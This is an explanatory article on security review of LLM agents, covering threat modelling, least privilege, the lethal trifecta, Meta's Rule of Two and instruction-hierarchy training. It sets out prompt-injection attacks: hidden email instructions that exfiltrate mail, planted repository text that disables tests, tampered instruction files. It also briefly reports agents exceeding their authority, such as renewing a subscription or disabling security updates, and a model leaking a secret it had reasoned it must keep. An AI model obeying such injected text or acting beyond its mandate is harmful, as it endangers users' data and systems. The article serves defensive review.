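# Application security review of LLM-based agents: instructions, dependencies, tools, memory and delegation

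## What an LLM agent consists of and what application security review is

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, works in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through tools to reach a goal. For example, coding agents edit files and run tests, and email agents search a mailbox and send replies. In an application security review, an organisation finds out how someone could abuse a piece of software and decides whether to allow its use. Security teams developed this practice for programs whose code determines their behaviour. An agent's behaviour also depends on the text it receives while running, so reading the code leaves much of that behaviour unexamined.

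### The agent loop

A model on its own can only produce text. A second piece of software, the harness, turns that text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the developer's own machine:

1. The harness builds the context, which is all the text the model sees at one step. In Codex the context holds instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment in which commands run), the current working directory and the user's request.
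2. The harness sends the context to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a particular command.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the context.
4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

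Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a small job through such a cycle. A user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the source file and the test file, edits the source and requests another test run. All three tests pass, and the model writes a closing message. The job took three rounds with tool calls and one without. Longer jobs take far more, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls between one request and its answer.

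Because each round adds to the context, a sentence that the agent read in a file at the start can still be there many steps later. Harnesses do condense long conversations to save space, and the sentence may or may not survive that. The model's output is only a request. According to Anthropic, the model determines which tools to call, while the operator controls whether those calls run. If a call is refused, the model receives the refusal as the result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

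### The parts a reviewer meets

The model is usually the hardest part for a reviewer to inspect. Many organisations send their context to a provider's servers and get text back. Even a team that holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) cannot read them like source code.

Codex combines instructions from OpenAI, the developer's configuration and the user, and labels each item with a role. The roles, in decreasing order of priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. A role indicates how much weight the model should give an item, unlike a file permission, which the operating system enforces regardless of what the file contains.

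The harness runs the tool calls and keeps the agent's state. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a harness does not inherently isolate anything and that isolation depends on the environment around it. In Codex, for example, the sandbox covers the built-in shell tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools and data, run outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

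Tools are the functions and services an agent can use. The harness places each tool's name, description and parameters in the model's context as text, and what the tool returns goes there too. A compromised tool can therefore both run malicious code and feed malicious text to the model, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

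Many agents also have persistent memory, which is information that the harness stores in one session and puts back into the context in later ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent can keep acting on a corrupt entry long after the original source is gone.

Credentials are the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity. They determine what an agent can reach, regardless of what it has been asked to do. Finally, an agent may work with other agents, some of which it starts itself to handle part of a job. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* explains that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second spreads to the first. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly produced this 2026 guidance.

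The same agencies stress least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs, and only while the task needs it. Their examples of excessive access are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Reviewers also look for trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against agents, singles out two. One is where outside content such as web pages, uploaded documents and emails enters the context. The other is where the model's output reaches the tools. There, the survey advises treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validating its output before anything runs. The model's output should be treated as untrusted even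 though its weights belong to what the survey calls the trusted computing base, the components whose compromise undermines everything else.

### What application security review covers

Application security review is well established for ordinary software. *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a public draft of the Secure Software Development Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it reasonably well, though NIST says the framework is a basis for planning and not a checklist.

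The work starts at the design stage with threat modelling, one of the forms of risk modelling that NIST recommends. A threat model is a written account of what someone could attack, who might do it, how, and what stops them. The team then compares the design with the organisation's security requirements.

Code and dependency review come next. In one of NIST's examples, a designated code owner reviews and approves every change that other people make. Most software also contains a lot of code from elsewhere, so under the framework, organisations should keep provenance data, which records where each component came from and what has changed it. They can keep this data in, for instance, a software bill of materials, which lists every component of a release. Testing should use configurations like those customers will have.

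The review ends with a decision about release. NIST suggests that organisations set criteria for security checks in advance, record approvals, rejections and requests for exceptions, and make a senior leader or leadership team accountable for releasing software to production. Recording exceptions is important because it later shows who accepted a known weakness and why.

Much of this applies unchanged to agents. They run on ordinary machines, depend on ordinary packages and hold ordinary keys, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations to handle them within existing security frameworks. But application security review relies on two assumptions that don't hold for agents: that developers have fixed the possible sequences of actions in advance, and that the software won't treat data as instructions.

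### When nobody has written down the sequence of actions

OpenAI's guide uses invoice processing to illustrate how agents differ from software that follows a fixed path. Conventional software checks an invoice against set rules, pays it if it passes, and stops if it does not. An employee does the same job with more judgement. If the subscription to a document-signing service needed for invoice processing is about to lapse, the conventional program stops because renewals fall outside its rules. The employee recognises that renewing would be a new commitment and asks someone. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task and attempt the payment.

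If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, every component permits the payment, even though nobody has authorised the organisation to enter into the contract. A code reviewer could not have found this flaw by reading the program, because the model produced the decision to renew at run time, from its context, and no line of the program contains it.

Agents are also harder to test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may respond differently to identical prompts, because the model's output is partly random and because the rest of its context and its environment can change. One successful test is fairly good evidence that a conventional payment rule works, but it is much weaker evidence for an agent, which is why researchers who attack agents report success rates over many attempts.

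### When data acts as instructions

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool, and the attacker may have no access to the system.

The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email agent. A stranger sends the user a message with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. When the user later asks the agent to go through the day's mail, the harness fetches the messages, including the stranger's, and appends them to the context. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it requests a search of the mailbox and then an outgoing email, and the harness runs both calls with the user's credentials. The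 mail server receives a message from a legitimate account. The attack works without a leaked password or a malfunctioning tool, and the stranger needs only the user's email address.

Agents are harder to defend when they read outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 withstood direct prompt injection better than attacks through tools and external content.

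Security engineers have dealt with the problem of data and commands sharing a channel before. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces it to the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Phone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases have a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in, say, a web form field and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately.

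In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so engineers had a distinction to enforce. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (the fragments into which software cuts text) and predicts the next token. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the stranger's email and the labels that mark their roles. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to certain labels, or by marking outside content so that it stands out. But David C argues that these measures add a distinction the underlying technology doesn't make, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL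 injection. OpenAI made a similar assessment of its own browser agent that month. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

This argument applies only to the model, so other parts of the system could still provide separation. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, a design that converts the user's request into a program in a restricted language. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules on it. Those rules hold however the model interprets a stranger's email. The Forum cautions that deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well.

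It is therefore better for a reviewer to ask what the agent could do when an injection succeeds than whether prompt injection has been fixed. David C measures this by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to a coding agent that finds instructions in a repository to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Even if the model complies, repository rules that it cannot change should block the unsafe changes, and the agent should be allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it.

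### Three kinds of approval

People who discuss control over agents often say "approval" and mean different things by it.

Release approval is an organisation's decision to allow an agent into use with a particular model, instructions, tools and permissions. It covers everything the agent could do under those permissions. OpenAI advises security chiefs deciding whether an agent is ready for production to establish who is accountable for it, what it can reach and which actions it can complete without another decision. It also advises them to review the agent again when it gains tools, data access or autonomy.

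Action approval is a user's or operator's consent to a single step, such as sending one email. In its default mode, Anthropic's agent software sends any tool call that no rule already allows to an approval function supplied by the developer, and refuses the call if there is none. Developers can also add automatic checks that can block a call before it runs. Approval can catch a bad step, but users tire of prompts, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that people who click through them create only an illusion of oversight. Approval also covers only the step in question, so a user who declines to send a suspicious draft does not undo the agent's reading of the confidential records that went into it.

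An agent approves its own work when its model judges that its output is sound, that its next step is safe, or that a step needs no human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. The other two judgments also call for caution, because any hidden text in the context that swayed the model's choice of action is still there when the model assesses that action. A separate review model is some improvement. OpenAI considers one useful for flagging doubtful cases, but never as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

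The question of who should have the final say over an agent is about who approves its release. "Self-approval" here means that the team that built the system is also the only one to approve its release. This can happen even if the agent asks its user's permission before every step.

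## How a reviewer traces untrusted input to a harmful action

A threat model of an agent has to connect the places where an attacker could insert text that the model will read with the actions that could do serious harm. OpenAI advises reviewers to trace the path from untrusted content to a requested action, then identify the independent boundary that limits the action's effect. A boundary is independent if it holds regardless of what the model decides. A mail server that rejects messages to outside addresses is an independent boundary, but an instruction telling the agent to ignore suspicious emails is not.

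### The procedure

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, go through an agent stage by stage and ask what could go wrong at each. Dehghantanha draws attacks as paths through the system, and OpenAI explains where to put controls. Put together, their advice amounts to a review in seven steps:

1. List the agent's parts and who is responsible for each.
2. Write down the task the agent has authority to do.
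3. Mark each input by how far the organisation can trust its source.
4. List what the agent can read, change and contact.
5. Trace the paths from low-trust inputs to consequential effects.
6. For each path, name the control outside the model that stops it.
7. Record the harm that remains and the changes that would reopen the review.

A whole system is hard to model at once, so OpenAI suggests starting with separate components: the keys and tokens, the software and machines the agent runs on, the gateways that check its access requests, and its tools. For a token, the reviewer works out what a thief could do with it. For an outside service, the reviewer can ask the supplier for its threat model and past security audits. When a provider operates the harness, it often takes responsibility for securing that service and keeping customers separate, but the customer still decides who may use the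 agent, what data it may reach and when it needs approval.

The authorised task is usually narrower than the agent's permissions. A useful task statement covers what the agent may finish alone and where it must stop. Without one, a reviewer cannot recognise an unwanted action that every system permits.

Trust depends on who can write to a source. Dehghantanha treats user input, outside content and tool output as untrusted, and considers five kinds of attacker: outsiders who talk to the agent, people who control content it reads, people who tamper with its components, insiders, and people who have taken over a service it relies on. A taken-over service is easy to overlook because messages from a company's own email account look trustworthy even when an attacker controls the account. Díaz and colleagues also ask whether the agent acts at once or later, when the user may not be there to notice.

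Dehghantanha uses a graph to trace the input. Each node is a stage, such as a web page the attacker controls, the model's request for a tool call, or a changed file. Each link records the technique an attacker uses to get from one stage to the next and the conditions that technique needs. The reviewer then marks the links that a defence could cut. If several paths share a link, one control there can cut them all.

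Google's control outside the model is a policy engine, ordinary software that intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. It can also use the agent's history, for instance to block outgoing email just after the agent has read data from a suspicious source. Such rules are predictable and easy to test, but they account for little context. A user may want the agent to read a document and then send an email about it, but an attacker could use the same two steps to steal data. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that a simple static rule has difficulty telling these cases apart.

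OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, a payment system that enforces its own spending limit will apply it even to requests that arrive by a route the reviewer missed. The threat model should also cover how the team would detect, contain and repair any significant effects that could still occur.

### Reach, blast radius and the maximum completed effect

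OpenAI proposes three measures for the fourth and seventh steps. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is needed.

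Suppose an agent summarises customer cases and replies to customers. It can read sensitive records and send messages, so its reachable surface is broad. If it sends replies without approval, its maximum completed effect could be sending someone's confidential file to a stranger. If the company requires a person to approve every message, the agent can still read the same records, but the most it can do by email on its own is write a draft.

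That improvement depends on how completely the review lists the ways data can leave the system. If the agent can also make web requests, it might disclose the file through one of them without producing a message for anyone to approve. OpenAI therefore advises limiting what the agent reads as well as what it sends. Although reading doesn't change the database, it can lead to a disclosure that nobody can reliably undo.

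OpenAI gives no unit or formula for these measures. They are most useful for comparing two designs, or the same agent before and after a change. The guide emphasizes outcomes that are irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards, and two reviewers could reasonably rank these outcomes differently.

### What to confirm for each class of attack

OpenAI also lists eight classes of attack or failure, with something to validate for each:

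| Attack or failure | What can happen | What the reviewer confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The agent acts outside its task, for example by changing records or sending information | Untrusted content cannot authorise a sensitive action |
| Tool misuse and excessive agency | Approved tools combine to produce an effect the business did not intend | Chains of actions stay within the task, as well as single actions |
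| Identity and delegation abuse | The agent works with stolen or excessive authority | Authentication, limits on authority and revocation work, and nobody can reuse an old request |
| Supply-chain compromise | A compromised or changing integration brings in unsafe behaviour | New capabilities and updates go through review |
| Context and memory poisoning | A harmful influence carries over to other tasks or users | Stored context stays isolated, goes through review and cannot silently redirect sensitive actions |
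| Sensitive-data disclosure | Protected information crosses an approved boundary | Limits on data access and external actions hold |
| Runaway or cascading execution | Repeated actions disrupt services, cost money or spread errors | Execution and delegation have enforced limits |
| Control and audit tampering | Safeguards or evidence become weaker, or someone gets round them | Controls keep working and each action has a traceable author |

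Most entries in the last column concern the system around the model, so a test of them isn't passed just because the model ignores a planted instruction. That result is evidence about the model, but the control was never triggered. To check the control, the tester can make the forbidden request directly with the agent's credentials and see whether the affected system refuses it.

OpenAI calls the classes illustrative and recommends using established catalogues alongside them. Microsoft's STRIDE scheme sorts threats into types such as spoofing and tampering. MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI systems.

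### A coding agent in a hostile repository

OpenAI's example of a coding agent that encounters hostile instructions in a repository shows how the steps fit together. A developer has asked the agent to fix a bug in a parser, which turns raw text into structured data. The agent is allowed to read the code in a private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for other developers to review. It is not allowed to bypass security controls or put code into production. The hostile instructions tell it to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test.

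The reviewer should mark the repository's content as low-trust even though the repository is private. Privacy restricts who can read the files, but developers often copy in material written elsewhere.

If the model follows the planted text, other parts of the system have to prevent the damage:

| Harmful effect | Control that stops it | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The unapproved package enters the project | Dependency policy blocks it | The agent wastes time, and an approved package could itself be malicious |
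| The security test stops running on the main code | Repository rules block the unsafe change | The agent can still propose the change |
| Altered code reaches production | The agent can propose a fix but cannot merge it | A person could approve a harmful change by mistake |
| Private code or keys leave the environment | Egress controls, which restrict outgoing connections, block unapproved destinations | Data could still leave through a permitted destination |

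OpenAI mentions only wasted time and a harmful proposal as remaining risks. The other entries in the last column follow from the limits of each control.

Running the approved tests executes code from the repository, and an attacker who can plant instructions there may also be able to alter that code. The attacker's code would then run even if the model behaved perfectly. A dependency policy does not help with this. The test process has to run in a contained environment that cannot reach production systems or valuable credentials.

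With these controls in place, the most the planted text can cause is a draft pull request, plus whatever the test process can do inside its environment. If the team later lets the agent merge its own changes whenever the tests pass, the planted text could alter code in the main branch, and a disabled test would make that easier. Because this can happen even if the model, tools and planted text stay the same, the new merge permission belongs on the list of changes that reopen an earlier approval.

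Sometimes fixing the bug will require a new package. OpenAI says operators should be able to see which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, because people who cannot get legitimate work done tend to move to tools with less oversight.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Tracing paths takes time, so a reviewer with dozens of agents to assess needs to find the dangerous ones first. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a quick screen in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent fetch private data and send it out.

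People can assemble this combination without noticing. An email tool exposes the agent to untrusted content because anyone can email the user. Any tool that makes web requests, even just to load an image, can send data out. GitHub's official MCP server had all three properties by itself: it could read public issues filed by strangers, open private repositories and create pull requests. Willison says vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this type that he had collected, usually by blocking the route used to send data out. Vendors can do little for users who connect tools from different suppliers.

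The screen does not count filters that try to detect attacks as protection. Willison considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. A few months later, Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) described a study in which attacks got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

As Willison acknowledges in that later post, the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes records on a stranger's instructions may never send anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this with a broader set of properties, of which an agent should have at most two in any one session:

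- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three in the same session, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and needs human approval or some other reliable means of validation.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, and each way of satisfying the rule limits what the assistant can do. Without A, it processes mail only from trusted senders, so it can't help with messages from strangers. Without B, it works in something like a test environment with no sensitive data, so it is of little use for managing a real inbox. If C is restricted, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft.

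Which capability to restrict depends on the product. Meta's example of a travel assistant can process untrusted input and access private data, so it asks the user to confirm bookings and payments and does not visit web addresses it has constructed itself. A research agent that browses freely can process untrusted input and communicate externally, so it works in a browser without the user's logged-in sessions. An internal coding agent can access production systems and change them, so the company filters what it reads by author. An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. For example, it could search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, presumably because text from the web is still in the context.

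The parser-fixing agent has all three properties. It reads low-trust text, has access to private code and can change files, so under the rule it needs supervision. In OpenAI's design, the agent has to stop at the merge and a person decides whether to go ahead.

Willison called the rule the best practical advice available while reliable defences were lacking, but soon found a flaw in it. Commenting as simonw in a thread on *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads hostile text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

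Meta also does not specify whether "changing state" includes writing to the agent's own stored notes. If such writes don't count, an agent could read hostile text in one session, save some of it, and act on it in a later session that appears to have only B and C.

Meta says the rule leaves some problems open, including agent mistakes and excessive privileges, and notes that a user might confirm a warning without reading it. It also admits that the rule is a poor fit for some sought-after uses, such as background work where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. An agent that fails either screen should therefore go to the front of the queue for a full review, but one that passes may still be able to do considerable damage, especially if it combines A and C.

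### Public frameworks

Published frameworks help a reviewer notice what a first trace missed. They divide the subject differently, so they are useful for different things.

Díaz and colleagues organise their questions by the stages of an agent's work, from taking in input to displaying the result, and group the harms into rogue actions and disclosure of sensitive data. Their questions suit a design that the team can still change, and they cover the display stage, which a list of tools would leave out. When the application displays the agent's answer, after the last tool call, the user's browser may load an image from an address that the agent wrote, and that address can carry private data to whoever runs the server.

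OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of common web application flaws, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. According to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, hundreds of people contributed, and a review board included experts from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute.

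Their launch post presents all ten risks as ones early adopters have experienced, but it names an incident or exploit for only six. It names none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or human trust. Those four risks may still be real, but a reviewer might reasonably consider the lack of examples when deciding where to spend time.

The entries also overlap. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example of goal hijack in which hidden text makes an email assistant send old messages and attachments outside the company instead of summarising a thread. The same attack misuses a legitimate tool, which is a separate entry. A team that works through the ten entries one by one could therefore record the same path twice, or stop at the hijack without following it to the outgoing email. The list works better as a check after the team has traced the paths.

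In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners sort risks by whether the weakness lies in privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure or accountability. Some of these risks need no attacker. In one example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. A review that starts only from untrusted input would miss that, so the reviewer should also ask what the agent might do wrong when none of its input is malicious.

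The agencies say that analysing components one at a time is insufficient, because problems often arise from interactions between them. OpenAI likewise treats separate component models as a first stage, before asking how threats would affect the whole system. For the wider analysis, the agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts from unacceptable losses and works back to the control failures that could cause them. This complements forward tracing, which starts from an attacker's text.

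The agencies and OpenAI disagree more sharply over which tasks to give agents at all. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work until security practices and evaluation methods mature. OpenAI, which sells agents, assumes in its guide that controls can make higher-impact work acceptable, and describes how to contain agents while they handle invoices, customer records and production code. Under the agencies' advice, a reviewer could reject a proposed use at the second step, before tracing any paths.

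NIST has not yet completed its guidance on securing agents. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts those controls for a particular kind of system. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among five planned use cases. NIST changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

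As of that update, the page had a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no draft overlay for agents. The outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), puts the agent volume last of five and schedules the final versions for 2027.

A more recent NIST draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), does deal with agents, but its purpose is to set out a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, along with common terminology. NIST (2026) announced the draft on November 9, described its focus as attacks on agentic systems and invited comments until December 18. The draft may help reviewers name the paths they find. Organisations that build their security programmes on SP 800-53 still have to work out for themselves which of its controls apply to an agent.

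## Reviewing the agent's instructions

Instructions are the text an agent's operators want the model to follow, unlike emails, web pages and tool results, which the model should use only as information. A reviewer checks how the instructions limit the task, who can change them, and whether any protection depends on the model obeying them.

### Where the instructions come from

The system prompt is standing text, normally hidden from users, at the start of the context. OWASP uses the term for text that the application's builder supplies, but in OpenAI's scheme the model's provider writes the system message and the builder writes a developer message that ranks below it.

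Coding agents also take instructions from the developer's settings and from project instruction files. Project instruction files are text files in a repository, like AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, with directions for working on the project, for example which test command to run. Many applications use prompt templates, which are instructions with gaps that the software fills at run time with details such as a customer's name or the text of a support ticket.

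| Text | How it reaches the context | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's system message | The provider adds it to each request | The provider's staff |
| Application's system prompt and developer settings | The application or harness sends it with each request | Anyone who can edit the code or configuration that holds it |
| Project instruction file | The harness reads it from the repository | Anyone whose changes reach the repository, possibly including the agent |
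| Prompt template | The application fills the gaps and sends the result | The building team writes the fixed text, and whoever supplies the data controls the rest |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that the usual ranking gives equal authority to every instruction in the same type of message. So if a prompt template pastes a customer's ticket into the developer message, the customer's words get the developer's authority. The template alone may look harmless, so the reviewer should ask for the complete context from a real run.

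### Who can change the text

Project instruction files complicate the trust markings in a threat model. The reviewer of the parser-fixing agent marked the whole repository as low-trust, but the harness may load one of its files as instructions. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that a malicious pull request, or the agent itself, could alter such a file and influence every later session. For example, an attacker might add a line that exempts one folder from security checks. Every developer who then downloads the project would run an agent with that line in its context, and no test would fail because the line isn't code.

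The cheat sheet recommends reviewing changes to these files as strictly as changes to the build and release pipeline. Each change should require explicit approval, and an automatic check should flag any pull request that touches a known instruction file. The agent shouldn't be able to rewrite its own file without a developer's approval. Existing files also need an audit for lines that weaken security controls or direct the agent to ignore certain files.

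A person reviewing a file on screen can approve text that differs from what the model receives, because some characters are invisible in most editors. OWASP advises scanning pull requests for these characters.

Code review bots need particular care because they process pull requests from strangers and sometimes have access to the organisation's secrets. If a bot loads the instruction file from the proposed change, a stranger's version takes effect before anyone has approved it. Loading the file from the main branch avoids this.

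Unlike a file in a repository, a system prompt edited in a web console or a database may have no record of who changed it and when. Without that record, nobody can establish which instructions the agent had when something went wrong. Release approval covers an agent with particular instructions, so it should identify their exact version. A later edit that widens the task or removes a prohibition should reopen the review.

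### How models rank conflicting instructions

The instruction hierarchy is a rule for which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2024. OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest priority, is system, developer, user, and tool. Text from web pages and other third parties usually arrives as tool output.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper on training models to follow the hierarchy, define it with sets. They start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and take the roles in order of priority. Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the i-th role's instructions. Then:

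Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Each role can further narrow the choice of responses, but if no remaining response would satisfy a role's instructions, the model ignores the conflicting instructions. For example, if the system message requires English, a user who asks for a three-sentence summary gets three sentences in English, but one who asks for French still gets English.

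Under this definition, the model should follow a lower-ranking instruction whenever it is compatible with every higher-ranking one. Read literally, that would let text in a tool result add a new task, as long as no higher-ranking instruction ruled it out. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) closes this gap by also counting an action as a conflict if it falls outside the scope that higher-ranking sources have authorised. The model must then infer that scope from its instructions, which is hard if they are vague.

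### Checking the wording

A bounded objective makes the agent's scope clear. "Help the finance team with invoices" leaves room for the agent to renew a lapsed software subscription, as in OpenAI's invoice example. With "Pay invoices that match an approved purchase order, and ask before making any new commitment", the agent would have to ask before renewing. The reviewer can compare the agent's stated objective with the task statement in the threat model and look for any action that only one of them allows.

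Prohibitions should name an action that a tester can check for. A tester can't easily tell whether an agent has obeyed "be careful with customer data", but can check whether it put one customer's records in a reply to another. The instructions should also specify when the agent should stop, since the operator may not want it to try another route after a refusal.

Conflicts build up as different people add text. A repository may contain both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, written for different tools, and a team may update one and forget the other. In one of their checks, Guo and colleagues used a version of the hierarchy that favours the later of two instructions with equal rank. The order in which the harness loads files can therefore decide which rule applies, even if nobody chose that order with security in mind.

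Zhang and colleagues tested how well models resolve such conflicts when nobody is attacking them. Their benchmark has 853 tasks in which each conflicting instruction is labeled with one of up to 12 priority levels. In the coding tasks, for instance, the model might receive several incompatible indentation rules and have to follow the one with the highest priority. The best models passed fewer than half of the tasks, and scores fell as the number of levels grew. Changing only the format of the labels lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

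The scoring is strict, though. Each coding task has about six winning style rules, and a model fails the task if it breaks any of them or if the code doesn't work. A model that followed each of six rules 86% of the time, independently, would pass only about 40% of such tasks, so the models probably handled most individual conflicts correctly. Even so, a team can often remove a contradiction in a few minutes, so it makes little sense to have the model resolve it on every run.

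Wording can also give text more influence than its priority warrants. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier research in which models responded more to signs of authority or expertise than to formal priority markers. If a line in a project file is worded as a rule from the security team, the reviewer should confirm that the security team wrote it.

### How training works and how far it helps

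Developers have to train models to follow the hierarchy, because the role labels are just text in the context. In IH-Challenge, each training task has a high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering in a certain format, an empty space for a lower-priority message, and a short program that checks the response. A second model, the attacker, fills the space, testing messages on the model in training and revising them based on the results. The model in training earns a reward when its response still satisfies the high-priority instruction.

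A model could earn many of these rewards by refusing everything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the model refused far more often.

Training on the instruction hierarchy raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of the hierarchy. Before the training, the model resisted 44% of the prompt injections in OpenAI's internal set, and afterward it resisted all of them. Its resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, rose only from 88% to 91%, and its score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

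Fixed tests like these flatter a defence, because real attackers can change their approach after a failure. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success, and let them refine their attempts:

| Model | Tasks in which an attacker succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After hierarchy training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second check of each response | 7.1% | 0.2% |

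Training the defender cut the attackers' success rate per attempt by about two-thirds, but an attacker who can keep sending messages needs to succeed only once. In a further experiment, an attacking model trained against the improved defender succeeded more often as its training went on.

Researchers are still improving the training data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) takes two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce a preferred and a rejected answer for the model to learn from.

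Models can also stop following their instructions as the context grows. Kariyappa and Suh, of NVIDIA, placed zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between a system instruction and a later request that conflicted with it. Failures generally became more common as the distance grew. In one small test, the system prompt required English and the user later asked for French. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model, kept to English 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange and never after eight. That zero is an extreme result, since the model did much better on the researchers' larger set of rule-following tests. However, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls after reading its system prompt, which puts far more than eight exchanges between a prohibition and the point where it applies.

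The researchers also read the models' written reasoning to find where the failures began. Sometimes the reasoning left out the relevant instruction, and sometimes it included both instructions but ranked them wrongly. In other cases the reasoning was right but the response still broke the rule. One model wrote that it must not reveal a secret code, then restated its instructions in another form with the code included. A reviewer therefore can't treat a model's correct explanation of a rule as evidence that the model will follow it.

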